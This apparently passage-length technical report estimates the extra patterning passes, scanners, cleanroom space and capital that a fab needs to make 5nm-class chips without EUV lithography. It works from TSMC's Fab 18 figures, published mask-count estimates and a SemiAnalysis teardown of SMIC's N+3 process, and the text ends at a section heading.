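# Fab construction, cleanroom space and capital needed to compensate for low patterning throughput

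## Why slower patterning calls for a larger fab

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that turns blank silicon wafers into computer chips. Chipmakers measure its size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers (usually 300 mm across) that enter the line each month. A chipmaker without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing chip patterns, can still make very fine features with older machines, but it has to send each wafer through them more often, so the machines finish fewer wafers. To restore its output, the chipmaker has to buy more machines, and then house, power and staff them. Chinese chipmakers are in this position, and Beijing reportedly wants them to produce several times as many advanced chips as they do now.

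### What a fab does

A wafer passes through hundreds of steps over two to four months, according to the IEEE overview *Semiconductor device manufacture*. Machines deposit thin films, print a pattern, etch away what the pattern leaves uncovered, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, heat the wafer and polish it flat. They then repeat the cycle for the next layer. The work takes place in a cleanroom, where filters keep the air to a few particles per cubic metre, because a single particle in the wrong spot can destroy a transistor or short-circuit a wire.

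A machine called a track coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist. A scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying one layer's pattern, and projects a shrunken image onto the resist, one small field at a time until the wafer is full. The track develops the resist, an etcher cuts the pattern into the material below, and other tools clean and measure the result. An advanced wafer goes through this sequence, called a patterning pass, 80 or more times by IEEE's count and 100 or more by that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners.

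An extra exposure therefore adds work for far more than the scanner. The research firm SemiAnalysis bases its forecasts of equipment sales on this relationship. In its *Wafer Fab Equipment Model*, each lithography pass adds work for tracks, etchers, deposition tools and measuring instruments.

### Why 193 nm light cannot print the finest layers at once

The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

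**CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA**

Here CD is the critical dimension, the width of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and engineers can reduce it to a physical limit of 0.25.

The finest patterning method Chinese fabs use in production is immersion lithography, which shines 193 nm deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water between lens and wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that no scanner could reach an NA above 1 without the water; with it, the best machines reach 1.35. The formula then gives a limit of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or just under 36 nm. The scanner in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* comes close, printing 38 nm in production. Engineers usually speak of pitch, the combined width of a line and a space, so 38 nm means a pitch of 76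 nm. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) puts the practical limit of a single exposure at a pitch of about 80 nm.

A 5nm-class chip needs much less than that, though "5nm" is a label and not the size of anything on the chip. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* by Angstronomics, which used electron-microscope images of an Apple processor made by the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, puts the tightest wiring pitch on TSMC's 5nm process at 28 nm. The tightest pitch on its 7nm process is 40 nm. Multi-patterning, which builds one dense layer out of several exposures or film-deposition steps, can reach 28 nm with 193 nm light. Splitting a layer in two reduces the pitch from 76 nm to 38 nm, which is just enough for the 7nm wiring, but the tightest 5nm wiring needs a split into three or four.

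EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Although standard EUV scanners have an NA of only 0.33, they print lines 13 nm wide (*A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, 2026). That is a pitch of 26 nm, which they can print in one exposure. Chinese fabs have no such scanners because export controls, adopted under American pressure, have blocked their sale to China since 2019 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). ASML says it has never shipped one there (Reuters, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*), and China still could not make its own in July 2026 (Euronext, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, 2026).

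### From passes to wafers

Planners work out a fab's capacity by comparing the machine hours that the wafers need with the machine hours that the fab can supply. FabTime (2004), a company that sells software to fab managers, described the usual method, which takes one group of similar tools at a time. The supply is the number of tools, times the hours in the period, times their availability, meaning the share of the time in which they are fit to run. (FabTime also takes off the hours that go into redoing faulty work.) The need is the number of wafer visits divided by the number of wafers that a tool handles in an hour. If the need exceeds the supply, the plan fails. If the two are equal, the group is carrying as many wafers as it can:

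**wafers per month = tools × hours × availability × wafers per hour ÷ passes per wafer**

Ten scanners that each expose 200 wafers an hour and are available 80% of the time can make 1,152,000 exposures in a 30-day month (720 hours). That is enough for the fab to start 57,600 wafers a month if each wafer needs 20 exposures, but only 28,800 if each needs 40, even though the scanners run at the same speed. The fab would need ten more scanners to get back to 57,600.

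Apart from the number of tools, the other terms in the formula offer little help. Raising availability from 80% to 90% would be an achievement for any fab, but it would recover only one eighth of the missing wafers. Chinese chipmakers also have little spare capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker and its only one with a 7nm-class process, ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older lines, but it does not suggest that many machines are idle.

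The formula holds for etchers, deposition tools and measuring instruments as well as for scanners. Each type of tool has its own speed and number of visits per wafer, and the group with the least capacity limits the output of the whole fab. SMIC has run into this problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not get it into production lines within the year because supporting equipment was still missing.

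Patterning with immersion scanners is slower even though the scanners themselves process more wafers an hour than EUV scanners do. ASML rates its NXT:2050i immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour, or about 12 seconds a wafer. The NXE:3600D, an EUV scanner of the kind TSMC uses for 5nm chips, processes 160 an hour, and its successor over 220, according to van Gerven in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. Two immersion exposures therefore take about 24 seconds of scanner time, only slightly more than the 22 or so for one exposure on the NXE:3600D. Much of the extra work falls on the tools around the scanner, which have to coat, develop, etch, clean and measure the wafer twice.

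Rated speeds also overstate how many wafers a machine processes in a month. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast that includes an estimate of world chip capacity, assumed 160 wafers an hour, 84% uptime and 20 EUV steps per wafer. It estimated that one EUV scanner could process about 60,000 wafers a year, or roughly 98,000 exposures a month. ASML's own rule of thumb, quoted in AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019*, was one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafer starts a month, which is less than half that rate. Scanners were slower in 2019, but that explains only part of the gap, since ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* claims a gain of 15% to 20% over the previous model. The rest probably comes from downtime, rework, higher light doses than the rating assumes, and the spare capacity planners leave to prevent queues.

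A tool count based on data sheets is a minimum, and a fab might end up buying twice as many tools. The comparison between a fab with EUV and one without it is more reliable, because the tools in both fall short of their rated throughput and some of the error cancels out.

### The reference case

A 5nm-class process takes about 81 masks with EUV and about 115 without it, and the number of masks is roughly the number of exposures, or patterning passes, per wafer. If every pass used the same amount of machine time, a fab with enough tools to start 100,000 wafers a month at 81 passes could start only about 70,000 at 115. It would need 42% more patterning tools to return to 100,000. This is a first approximation, since passes differ a good deal in the tools they occupy.

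The volume is large but plausible. TSMC's capacity for its newer 2nm process is due to reach the same level, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

China is reportedly aiming for the same figure. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia reported, citing two unnamed people, that the country wants to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. One of them mentioned a further 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. The full text is in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, and the date comes from TrendForce's summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei didn't specify a period for the wafer figures. Tom's Hardware took them to mean wafer starts per month, which is the only reading that makes sense, because 100,000 a year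 would be about 8,300 a month, less than outside analysts think SMIC already makes.

How much capacity China still has to add is uncertain because estimates of what it has now disagree. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which understands that figure to include 22nm and 28nm lines. That would leave considerably less for 7nm. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nikkei's figure is for output while the others are for capacity, and a new line can take a long time to fill. To reach its first goal, China has to add more than 80,000 wafers a month if it starts from Nikkei's figure, or 40,000 if it starts from SemiAnalysis' figure for 2026.

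The 2030 goal would require five more fabs the size of the reference case, and it is attributed to one anonymous source. Nikkei itself doubted that China could expand so far without access to the best foreign equipment.

The reference case is somewhat harder than the first Chinese goal, which also includes 7nm-class wafers. SMIC's closest equivalent to a 5nm process is N+3, the third generation of its 7nm-class technology. SMIC uses it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. KrASIA describes N+3 as an enhanced 7nm process with performance meant to rival 5nm, so it need not match TSMC's dimensions on every layer.

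### Fab 18, the yardstick

No Chinese company publishes the floor area, headcount or cost of an advanced fab. SMIC does not describe any of its plants as "advanced", an executive told Nikkei. The practical approach is to start from a 5nm fab with EUV whose owner has disclosed its size, then add what the extra patterning passes require without EUV. This keeps the class of chip the same and changes only how it is printed.

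TSMC's Fab 18, in the Southern Taiwan Science Park near Tainan, is the company's main site for N5, a process with 10 to 14 EUV layers according to SemiWiki's *TSMC N5 Process Technology*. TSMC uses EUV there for the transistor gates and the tightest wiring, according to passages from its technical paper quoted in an article by the design-software company Cadence.

When TSMC broke ground on the site on 26 January 2018, it announced the first three phases (TSMC, 2018). By December 2022, when it gave new figures, the plan had grown to eight phases, and the later ones were for 3nm chips (TSMC, 2022).

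| | 2018 plan, phases 1–3 | 2022 statement, phases 1–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | over 160,000 m² | 58,000 m² per phase (464,000 m² in all) |
| Capacity | over 1 million wafers a year | not stated |
| Investment | over NT$500 billion | over NT$1.86 trillion |
| Permanent jobs | 4,000 | over 11,300 |
| Investment per phase | about NT$167 billion | about NT$233 billion |
| Jobs per phase | about 1,330 | about 1,410 |

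At the exchange rates of the time, NT$500 billion was about US$17 billion and NT$1.86 trillion about US$60 billion. TSMC estimates that each phase has about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab. The 2018 plan has 950,000 m² of total floor on a 42-hectare site, and cleanroom makes up only about a sixth of that floor.

The first three phases' one million wafers a year is about 83,000 a month. The reference case, 100,000 wafers a month with EUV, is 1.2 times as large, so in proportion it would need about 192,000 m² of cleanroom, NT$600 billion (about US$20 billion) and 4,800 staff. The 2022 figure for floor area gives a slightly larger cleanroom, about 209,000 m².

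TSMC planned to move equipment into phase 1 in the first quarter of 2019 and reach volume production in early 2020, two years after breaking ground. It planned to start building phase 2 in the third quarter of 2018 and begin production there in 2020, with both steps a year later for phase 3. SemiWiki dates the start of N5 volume production to the second quarter of 2020, so phase 1 was at most a few months late.

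These are the company's own round numbers, from a groundbreaking and a celebration, and some are more reliable than others. The floor area figures are consistent, since three phases of 58,000 m² come to 174,000 m², in line with the "over 160,000" given four years earlier. The number of jobs per phase also barely changed, though it excludes people who work on the site for suppliers and contractors.

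The capital cost is less certain. Investment per phase was 40% higher in the later statement than in 2018, no doubt partly because 3nm tools cost more. The 2018 figure is a better match for a 5nm fab, but TSMC gave it before buying most of the equipment. At the later figure per phase, the first three phases would have cost almost NT$700 billion.

Capacity is the least certain figure, and every per-wafer estimate depends on it. TSMC gave only a lower bound, and did not repeat it in 2022. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites an April 2022 rumour that TSMC was making 150,000 5nm wafers a month, 1.8 times the planned minimum for three phases. That would mean either that those phases produce more than TSMC promised or that N5 production had spread to other buildings. If the phases do produce more, an EUV fab needs less floor space and less money per wafer than the 2018 figures imply,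 and the baseline for the reference case is too high.

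## How many extra passes each wafer takes without EUV

The figure of 42% more patterning tools comes from two mask counts, 81 with EUV and 115 without. TSMC has published neither count, so outside analysts inferred both, largely from what the company has said at conferences about its process. Whether 115 is a fair estimate depends on what a fab has to do to replace one EUV exposure, which varies by layer.

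### How a fab splits a layer

The simplest method is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. The fab prints every other line and etches those lines into a hard mask, a tough film that holds the finished pattern until an etcher cuts it into the material below. It then repeats the whole pass, including cleaning and measuring, with a second photomask whose lines fall halfway between the first ones, which halves the pitch.

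The two halves of the pattern have to line up closely, because any shift narrows the gap on one side of every line and widens it on the other. A fab can add a third or fourth exposure to get below half the original pitch, but Fred Chen, who writes about lithography for SemiWiki, says chipmakers no longer favour this method.

They prefer self-aligned double patterning (SADP), which doubles the number of lines from a single exposure. The scanner prints lines at a wide pitch, and an etcher cuts them into a sacrificial film, leaving ridges known as cores or mandrels. A deposition tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film. An etcher then removes that film from the flat surfaces, so it remains only on the two sidewalls of each ridge. The fab dissolves the ridges, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, for each line the scanner printed. A last etch transfers the spacer pattern into the hard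 mask. Because each ridge sets the position of both its spacers, the fab has no second set of lines to align.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer sequence, using the spacers from the first round as cores for the second, so each printed line becomes four. The Belgian research institute imec used SAQP to make metal lines at a 32 nm pitch from a pattern printed at 128 nm, as its *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes. According to Semiconductor Digest, the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron said its own version takes one exposure, two spacer depositions, four plasma etches and two wet etches. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) has one fewer round, so by the same count it takes one exposure, one deposition, three plasma etches and one wet etch.

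Spacer methods produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs short wires with gaps between them, so the fab has to break the lines with further exposures. It uses cut masks, which mark pieces of line to remove, or block masks, which mark where the etcher must not cut a trench. A simple SADP layer needs one mandrel mask and one block mask, according to Abercrombie, writing for the design-software company Mentor Graphics. But in dense layers, the breaks are too close together for one immersion exposure to print them all, so the fab has to spread them over several masks.

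At 32 nm, imec's all-immersion option needs three block masks in addition to the exposure for the lines. Each mask adds a resist coat, an exposure and an etch. imec estimated that printing the blocks and vias (the vertical connections between metal layers) with EUV would reduce cost by 20%, even with SAQP still making the lines, and that printing the lines with EUV too would save only another 3%.

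Tokyo Electron's list does not include cleaning or measuring. The table below adds one clean after every plasma etch and one measurement after every exposure and every spacer. It counts one plasma etch per cut or block mask and leaves out hard masks and filler films.

| Steps for one layer | One EUV exposure | LELE | SADP with two cut masks | SAQP with three block masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
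| Spacer depositions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Etches, plasma and wet | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Cleans | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Measurements | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The SAQP layer takes four times as many exposures as the EUV layer but nine times as many etches. A fab that exposed and etched the same layer four times without spacers would also use four masks, but it would need only four etches. Mask count therefore reflects scanner work reasonably well but is a poor guide to etch and deposition work. One metal layer in a more advanced Intel process takes three EUV exposures, but SemiAnalysis puts the full sequence at more than 40 process steps, because it includes SADP and two cut masks.

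### Counting the masks in a 5nm-class process

TSMC's paper on N5 at the December 2019 International Electron Devices Meeting graphed mask counts for successive processes, but only relative to the company's 16nm process. Scotten Jones, who models process costs and covered the paper for SemiWiki, gave the values as 1.00 at 16nm, about 1.44 at 7nm and about 1.30 at 5nm. An analyst has to supply a count for one of the processes to convert these ratios into actual mask counts.

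| Estimate | N7 | N5 with EUV | N5 without EUV | Ratio of the N5 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChip | 87 | 81 | 115 | 1.42 |
| Jones, on SemiWiki | 78 | 70 | none given | none |
| Cutress | 90–95 | 75–80 | over 110 | about 1.4–1.5 |
| McLellan | none given | about 75 | over 100 | over 1.3 |

The figures in the top row come from WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process*. The other two sources are Cutress's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* (2019) and McLellan's *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (2020). McLellan estimated the numbers by eye from the bar graph.

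Much of the disagreement comes from the mask count at 16nm. Jones's 70 masks for N5 imply about 54 at 16nm, while Cutress assumed around 60. Multiplying 60 by TSMC's ratios gives 86 for N7 and 78 for N5, which is close to WikiChip's pair. The ratio between Jones's two numbers fits the graph best, but that does not show that the numbers themselves are right. There may be no single right count, since a chip with more metal layers needs more masks on the same process.

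For the extra work, the total matters less than the number of exposures that EUV saves. If a process has M masks in all, E of them EUV, and each EUV mask replaces r immersion masks, then going without EUV multiplies the mask count by

**1 + E × (r − 1) ÷ M**

TSMC disclosed only that the number of EUV layers, E, is above ten. Shilov (2019) reported up to 14, WikiChip estimates 11 to 13, and Jones estimated about 15.

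The value of r is harder to establish because TSMC gave three versions of it: more than four in the paper's text, more than three according to the presenter, Geoffrey Yeap, and five immersion masks to one EUV mask in a figure in the paper. McLellan suspects that without EUV some layers would need triple patterning and others quadruple. The figure appears to show one of the hardest cases. Dick James, who reviewed the paper for Semiconductor Digest, interpreted the pattern as a dense routing layer that would need SAQP or three exposures, plus a couple of cut masks (James). The paper's "more than four", however, covers cuts, contacts, vias and metal lines. An average somewhat above four would be consistent with all three versions, while an average between three and four would fit only Yeap's.

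Other companies put the ratio between three and five. ASML once compared 34 lithography steps with immersion to nine with EUV at 7nm, a ratio of 3.8 (Semiconductor Engineering, *7nm lithography choices*). Intel reported three to five times fewer process steps in the part of the flow that uses EUV (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Debuts Meteor Lake Die, 'Intel 4' Node*). *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* (Snyder, Light and Niroomand, 2021) uses five to one for 5nm logic on one slide and gives four to one for TSMC on another.

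WikiChip's explanation does not quite match its total of 115 masks. WikiChip says that 11 to 13 EUV masks replace about 35 immersion layers. Taken literally, that saves only 22 to 24 masks, so an 81-mask process would need 103 to 105 without EUV. The total of 115 works only if 35 is the net saving, in which case about 12 EUV masks replace about 46 immersion masks, or 3.8 each. The total is therefore about 105 if each EUV mask replaces about three immersion masks, and about 115 if each replaces about four.

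With 81 masks, 12 of them EUV, the formula gives 105 masks without EUV if r is three, 117 if it is four and 129 if it is five, for multipliers of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.59. Ten EUV layers that each replace three immersion masks would lower the multiplier to 1.25. Jones's process of 70 masks, with 15 EUV layers that each replace four, would raise it to 1.64. A reasonable range is therefore 1.25 to 1.65, with the reference case of 1.42 near the middle. If every exposure took the same scanner time, a fab with enough scanners to start 100,000 wafers a month with EUV could start between 61,000 and 80,000 without it.

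Samsung's and Intel's published comparisons fall at the two ends of this range. Samsung said that EUV reduced the total masks in its 7nm process, which is less dense than N5, by about 20%, which means a multiplier of 1.25. Intel 4, roughly the same generation as N5, has 20% fewer masks than its predecessor, and without EUV the number would have had to rise by 30%, according to TechPowerUp. If both percentages refer to the predecessor, the multiplier is 1.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.6.

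Etches increase more than exposures. Suppose half of the 12 EUV layers switch to SAQP with three block masks each, and the fab exposes and etches the other half, mostly contacts and vias, four times each. The 12 layers then take 48 exposures, 78 etches and 12 spacer depositions. If each of the other 69 masks comes with one etch, total etches rise 81%, from 81 to 147, while exposures rise 44%. The real increase in etches could be lower, since N5 probably uses spacers on some layers even with EUV, or higher, since some masks are only for implants and need no etch. Either way, a fab that bought 42% more of every tool would probably run short of etchers first.

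### What a teardown of SMIC's N+3 found

SMIC does not publish mask counts either, but its chips can be bought and examined. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). The team cut thin slices through logic and memory areas in two perpendicular directions and measured them with a transmission electron microscope. It did the same with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a 7nm-class process that uses some EUV.

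The table lists the spacing of the fins (upright slivers of silicon that carry current), of the transistor gates and of the lowest metal layers, M0 to M3. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers use to build logic.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Likely method on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | not identified |
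| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | SAQP |
| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm | SADP |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm | SADP |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 40 nm | not identified |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm | |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 | |

Ahmad and Wagner inferred the methods from regularities in the finished structures. The fins are unevenly spaced, but in both logic and memory their spacing fits a single printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm, divided by four. The M0 lines are too close together for one round of spacers, and their widths vary in a repeating group of four, as expected from SAQP. On M1 and M2, the variation fits a two-way split. The evidence comes from only a handful of cuts, but the pitches make other explanations unlikely.

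N+3 is 5% denser than N6, but not all of that comes from finer patterning. SMIC shortens the cell by placing the gate contact directly above the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. SMIC also uses only two fins per transistor, as TSMC does in its densest N6 cells. Both layout choices increase density without a tighter pitch.

A cross-section shows how the fab made the lines but not how many masks it used to cut them. An unsigned post on the SemiWiki forum estimates the number of exposures from the spacing of the breaks in each layer, as seen in images of the chip. For the older N+2, it estimates four exposures for M0 (SADP and three cut masks), four for M1, and three each for M2 and M3. Its estimate for N+3 differs only in M0, where SAQP would need three or four cut masks, for a total of four or five exposures. The post describes M1 as SAQP, while Ahmad and Wagner identify it as SADP,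 but the exposure count is the same either way.

On this reading, SMIC makes the four lowest metal layers of N+3 with 14 or 15 exposures, compared with 14 on N+2. The M0 pitch shrank by 19% with at most one extra mask, and most of the added work was another round of deposition and etching. A fab that could print each layer with one EUV exposure would need four, so the ratio is 3.5 to 3.75. That fits Yeap's "more than three" but falls short of the paper's "more than four". An anonymous forum post is weak evidence, and agreement with one of TSMC's two figures strengthens it only a little. The teardown company TechInsights has a firmer answer, having reconstructed the complete mask set according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but it has not made the total public.

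TechInsights found N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner sketch a successor, N+4, that would match N5 at 137.8 million transistors per mm². N+3 is about 18% less dense than that.

To get there, Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to reduce the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm. M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm, which would require SAQP. M1 would shrink to 36 nm and probably need SAQP too, unless SMIC relaxed it to 54 nm and accepted less flexible wiring. If M1 and M2 then took as many exposures as the forum post estimates for M0, the four lowest layers would need 15 to 18 exposures. They judge each of these changes plausible, but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

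### Ways to save masks

Chen (2024), in *Application-Specific Lithography*, disputes that a 5nm-class chip needs so many exposures. He starts from two versions of a 5nm standard cell in TSMC's 2019 paper, one for EUV and one for immersion. He puts both at 210 nm tall. The EUV version fits six wiring tracks at a pitch of 35 nm. The immersion version has 5.5 tracks, which relaxes the pitch to 38 nm, which SADP can just achieve.

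Chen's layer then needs three exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts. Two cut masks are enough because neighbouring lines are made of different materials, and an etch that removes one doesn't damage the other. A cut can therefore overlap the next line, and each mask only has to cut every other line, at a comfortable pitch of 76 nm. TSMC's figure had five immersion masks for what looks like a similar layer.

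Self-aligned schemes of this kind may go further. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* (Chen, writing as chentfred) details a variant of SAQP patented by SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that works closely with Huawei. The fab prints the cores, forms the first spacers and immediately cuts them with a second mask. It then deposits the next spacers, fills the gaps between them and uses a third mask to mark breaks in the filling. This takes three exposures for metal at a 28 nm pitch, which matches the tightest wiring on N5. However, the designer has to keep the breaks well apart, for instance by placing them on a diagonal grid. According to the forum post, ordinary designs probably would not comply, and adding a third cut mask, for four exposures in all, is more reasonable.

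Design rules can also save exposures on vias. If designers leave a gap of at least one metal pitch between the ends of neighbouring lines, a tight cluster of three vias needs two exposures instead of three or more (chentfred, *A Subtle Design Rule Implementation Can Significantly Reduce Multipatterning*).

In another SemiWiki article, Chen counted ten immersion masks against six EUV masks for one metal layer and the vias next to it, at metal pitches near 20 nm, well beyond the 5nm node. Using spacers to make the cuts and vias as well as the lines would reduce the ten immersion masks to six, though he acknowledges that the etching becomes much more complicated. This shifts work from scanners to etchers and deposition tools, so the total work falls by much less than the mask count.

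Chen also argues that EUV itself needs double exposures at the tightest pitches, because random variation in the light and the resist blurs the finest features. This would narrow the gap at 3nm and below. It applies less to N5, where TSMC reported more than ten layers with a single EUV exposure each. He also considers two immersion exposures much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and four immersion exposures cheaper than two with EUV. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) found immersion and EUV flows roughly equal in cost per wafer, before yield losses, but favoured EUV because it loses fewer chips and takes less time. The time saved matters most for a fab short of capacity.

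N+3 supports part of Chen's argument. SMIC kept M1 at 38 nm and M2 at 40 nm, at the limit of SADP, and got much of its density from layout. However, it used SAQP on M0, and the forum post lists three cut masks on M1 where Chen's scheme would have two. SMIC's plans do not suggest that it expects three exposures per layer to be enough. A patent application first filed in October 2024, for pitches down to 24 nm, uses up to five masks for one layer (chentfred, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*). The same five masks can also print areas of looser, more flexible wiring, so SMIC is using the scheme to give designers more freedom rather than to reduce the number of passes. Other Chinese researchers had considered six masks for a single 5nm layer in 2023, according to Chen.

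The relaxed layout also depends on a gate pitch that SMIC has not achieved. A cell 210 nm tall matches N5's density only at N5's gate pitch, which WikiChip lists as 51 nm, and N+3 is at 57 nm. At the 54 nm that Ahmad and Wagner expect next, the cell would have to be 198 nm tall to take up the same area, and its 5.5 tracks would have a pitch of 36 nm. That is below the 38 nm at which, by Chen's own account, immersion lithography starts to need far more exposures.

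If SMIC stays at N+3's density instead, it needs more silicon for the same circuit. Logic takes up about 1.2 times the area it would at 5nm-class density, and by Ahmad and Wagner's estimate the densest memory cells are 24% larger than those WikiChip lists for N5. Suppose relaxed layouts saved one immersion mask on each of the 12 layers, cutting the count from 117 to 105. Each wafer would take 10% fewer passes, but SMIC would have to process about a fifth more wafers for the same number of working circuits, so total passes would rise by about 9%. With these figures, a relaxed layout reduces total passes only if it enlarges the chip by less than about 11%.

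## The extra tools and what they cost

In the reference case, the fab replaces about 12 EUV exposures per wafer with about 46 immersion exposures, a net increase of 34. It needs many more immersion scanners, but at 2025 prices they cost about as much in total as the EUV scanners they replace, which are three times as expensive each. Most of the extra money goes on the machines that coat, etch, clean and measure the wafers.

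### Counting the scanners

At 100,000 wafer starts a month, 46 exposures per wafer come to 4.6 million exposures a month. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, the company's latest immersion machines have run more than 6,000 wafers a day, or 180,000 in a 30-day month. That is about 85% of what an NXT:2050i would process running nonstop at its rated speed. If every scanner matched this rate, the fab would need 26 more.

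The 12 EUV exposures per wafer come to 1.2 million a month. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, rates its current standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour. That speed assumes an exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, as van Gerven notes, and layers that need a higher dose take longer. Public figures on availability are old. In 2019, AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime* gave an average of about 75% for EUV scanners, or about 85% for customers who installed ASML's updates less often. At 85%, one NXE:3800E makes about 135,000 exposures a month, so the fab needs nine.

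Each EUV scanner therefore does the work of about 2.9 immersion scanners. The ratio was similar for older machines. Cutress compared an EUV scanner running at 175 wafers an hour with an immersion scanner running at 300 and assumed that one EUV exposure replaces four or five immersion exposures, which gives a ratio of 2.3 to 2.9.

SMIC's scanners may be slower than this. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) halved the 330 wafers an hour that ASML claimed for the NXT:1980Fi, a fast immersion model, to 165. They assumed that SMIC uses twice the light dose on which ASML based its figure and owns an older version of the machine. At 165 wafers an hour, a scanner makes at most 119,000 exposures a month, and the fab needs 39 extra scanners instead of 26.

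The same article estimated that 15 immersion scanners would let SMIC's first 7nm fab start 30,000 wafers a month, with 60 exposures each. This assumes the scanners never stop. At 85% availability, they could support about 25,000 wafers a month. However, only about 40 of the 60 exposures need such a good scanner, so the estimate overstates how much work these scanners must do.

ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) puts the company's capacity at around 130 immersion scanners in 2026, with plans to add 30% in 2027. A single fab of this size would need 26 to 39 scanners just to replace EUV, or 20% to 30% of ASML's 2026 capacity, on top of the immersion scanners it needs anyway. All these calculations assume that a Chinese fab can buy the machines, which ASML needs an export licence to ship.

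### Whether the EUV savings cover the scanner bill

ASML (2025) reports sales of 44 standard EUV scanners for €10.4 billion and 131 immersion scanners for €10.3 billion. The average prices are €237 million and €79 million, or about $268 million and $89 million at $1.13 to the euro, roughly the average rate for 2025. These averages cover several models and include used machines, which account for only about 2% of ASML's system sales.

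The EUV average is probably too low. ASML's *Financial performance* explains that many customers received part of the NXE:3800E's performance as a later upgrade, which moved a substantial part of the revenue out of system sales.

An EUV scanner thus costs 3.0 times as much as an immersion scanner and does 2.9 times as much work. The 26 immersion scanners cost $2.3 billion and the nine EUV scanners cost $2.4 billion, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either total.

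The result depends mainly on how many immersion exposures replace one EUV exposure.

| Immersion exposures per EUV exposure | Immersion scanners added | Cost | Saving on nine EUV scanners | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | $1.8bn | $2.4bn | −$0.6bn |
| 3.8 (reference case) | 26 | $2.3bn | $2.4bn | −$0.1bn |
| 5 | 34 | $3.0bn | $2.4bn | +$0.6bn |

The two bills are equal at a ratio of about four, near the middle of the range that chipmakers and analysts have given. If both types of scanner fall short of their ratings by the same proportion, both bills grow but remain equal.

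The costs no longer balance if only one type of scanner underperforms. If only the immersion scanners underperform, running at SMIC's assumed 165 wafers an hour, the 39 immersion machines cost $3.5 billion, a net increase of $1.1 billion. If only the EUV scanners do, with availability at the 2019 average of 75%, the fab would have needed 11 of them, and going without them saves a net $0.6 billion.

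Newer EUV machines cost about the same as older ones for each wafer of hourly capacity. Between 2023 and 2025, ASML's average EUV price rose 38%, from €172 million to €237 million, while the rated speed rose about 37%, from 160 wafers an hour to 220.

The cost of Fab 18 includes EUV scanners, so an estimate for a Chinese chipmaker based on it has to subtract their cost before adding that of the extra immersion scanners. This EUV saving doesn't give the chipmaker extra money to spend.

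### The tools around the scanner

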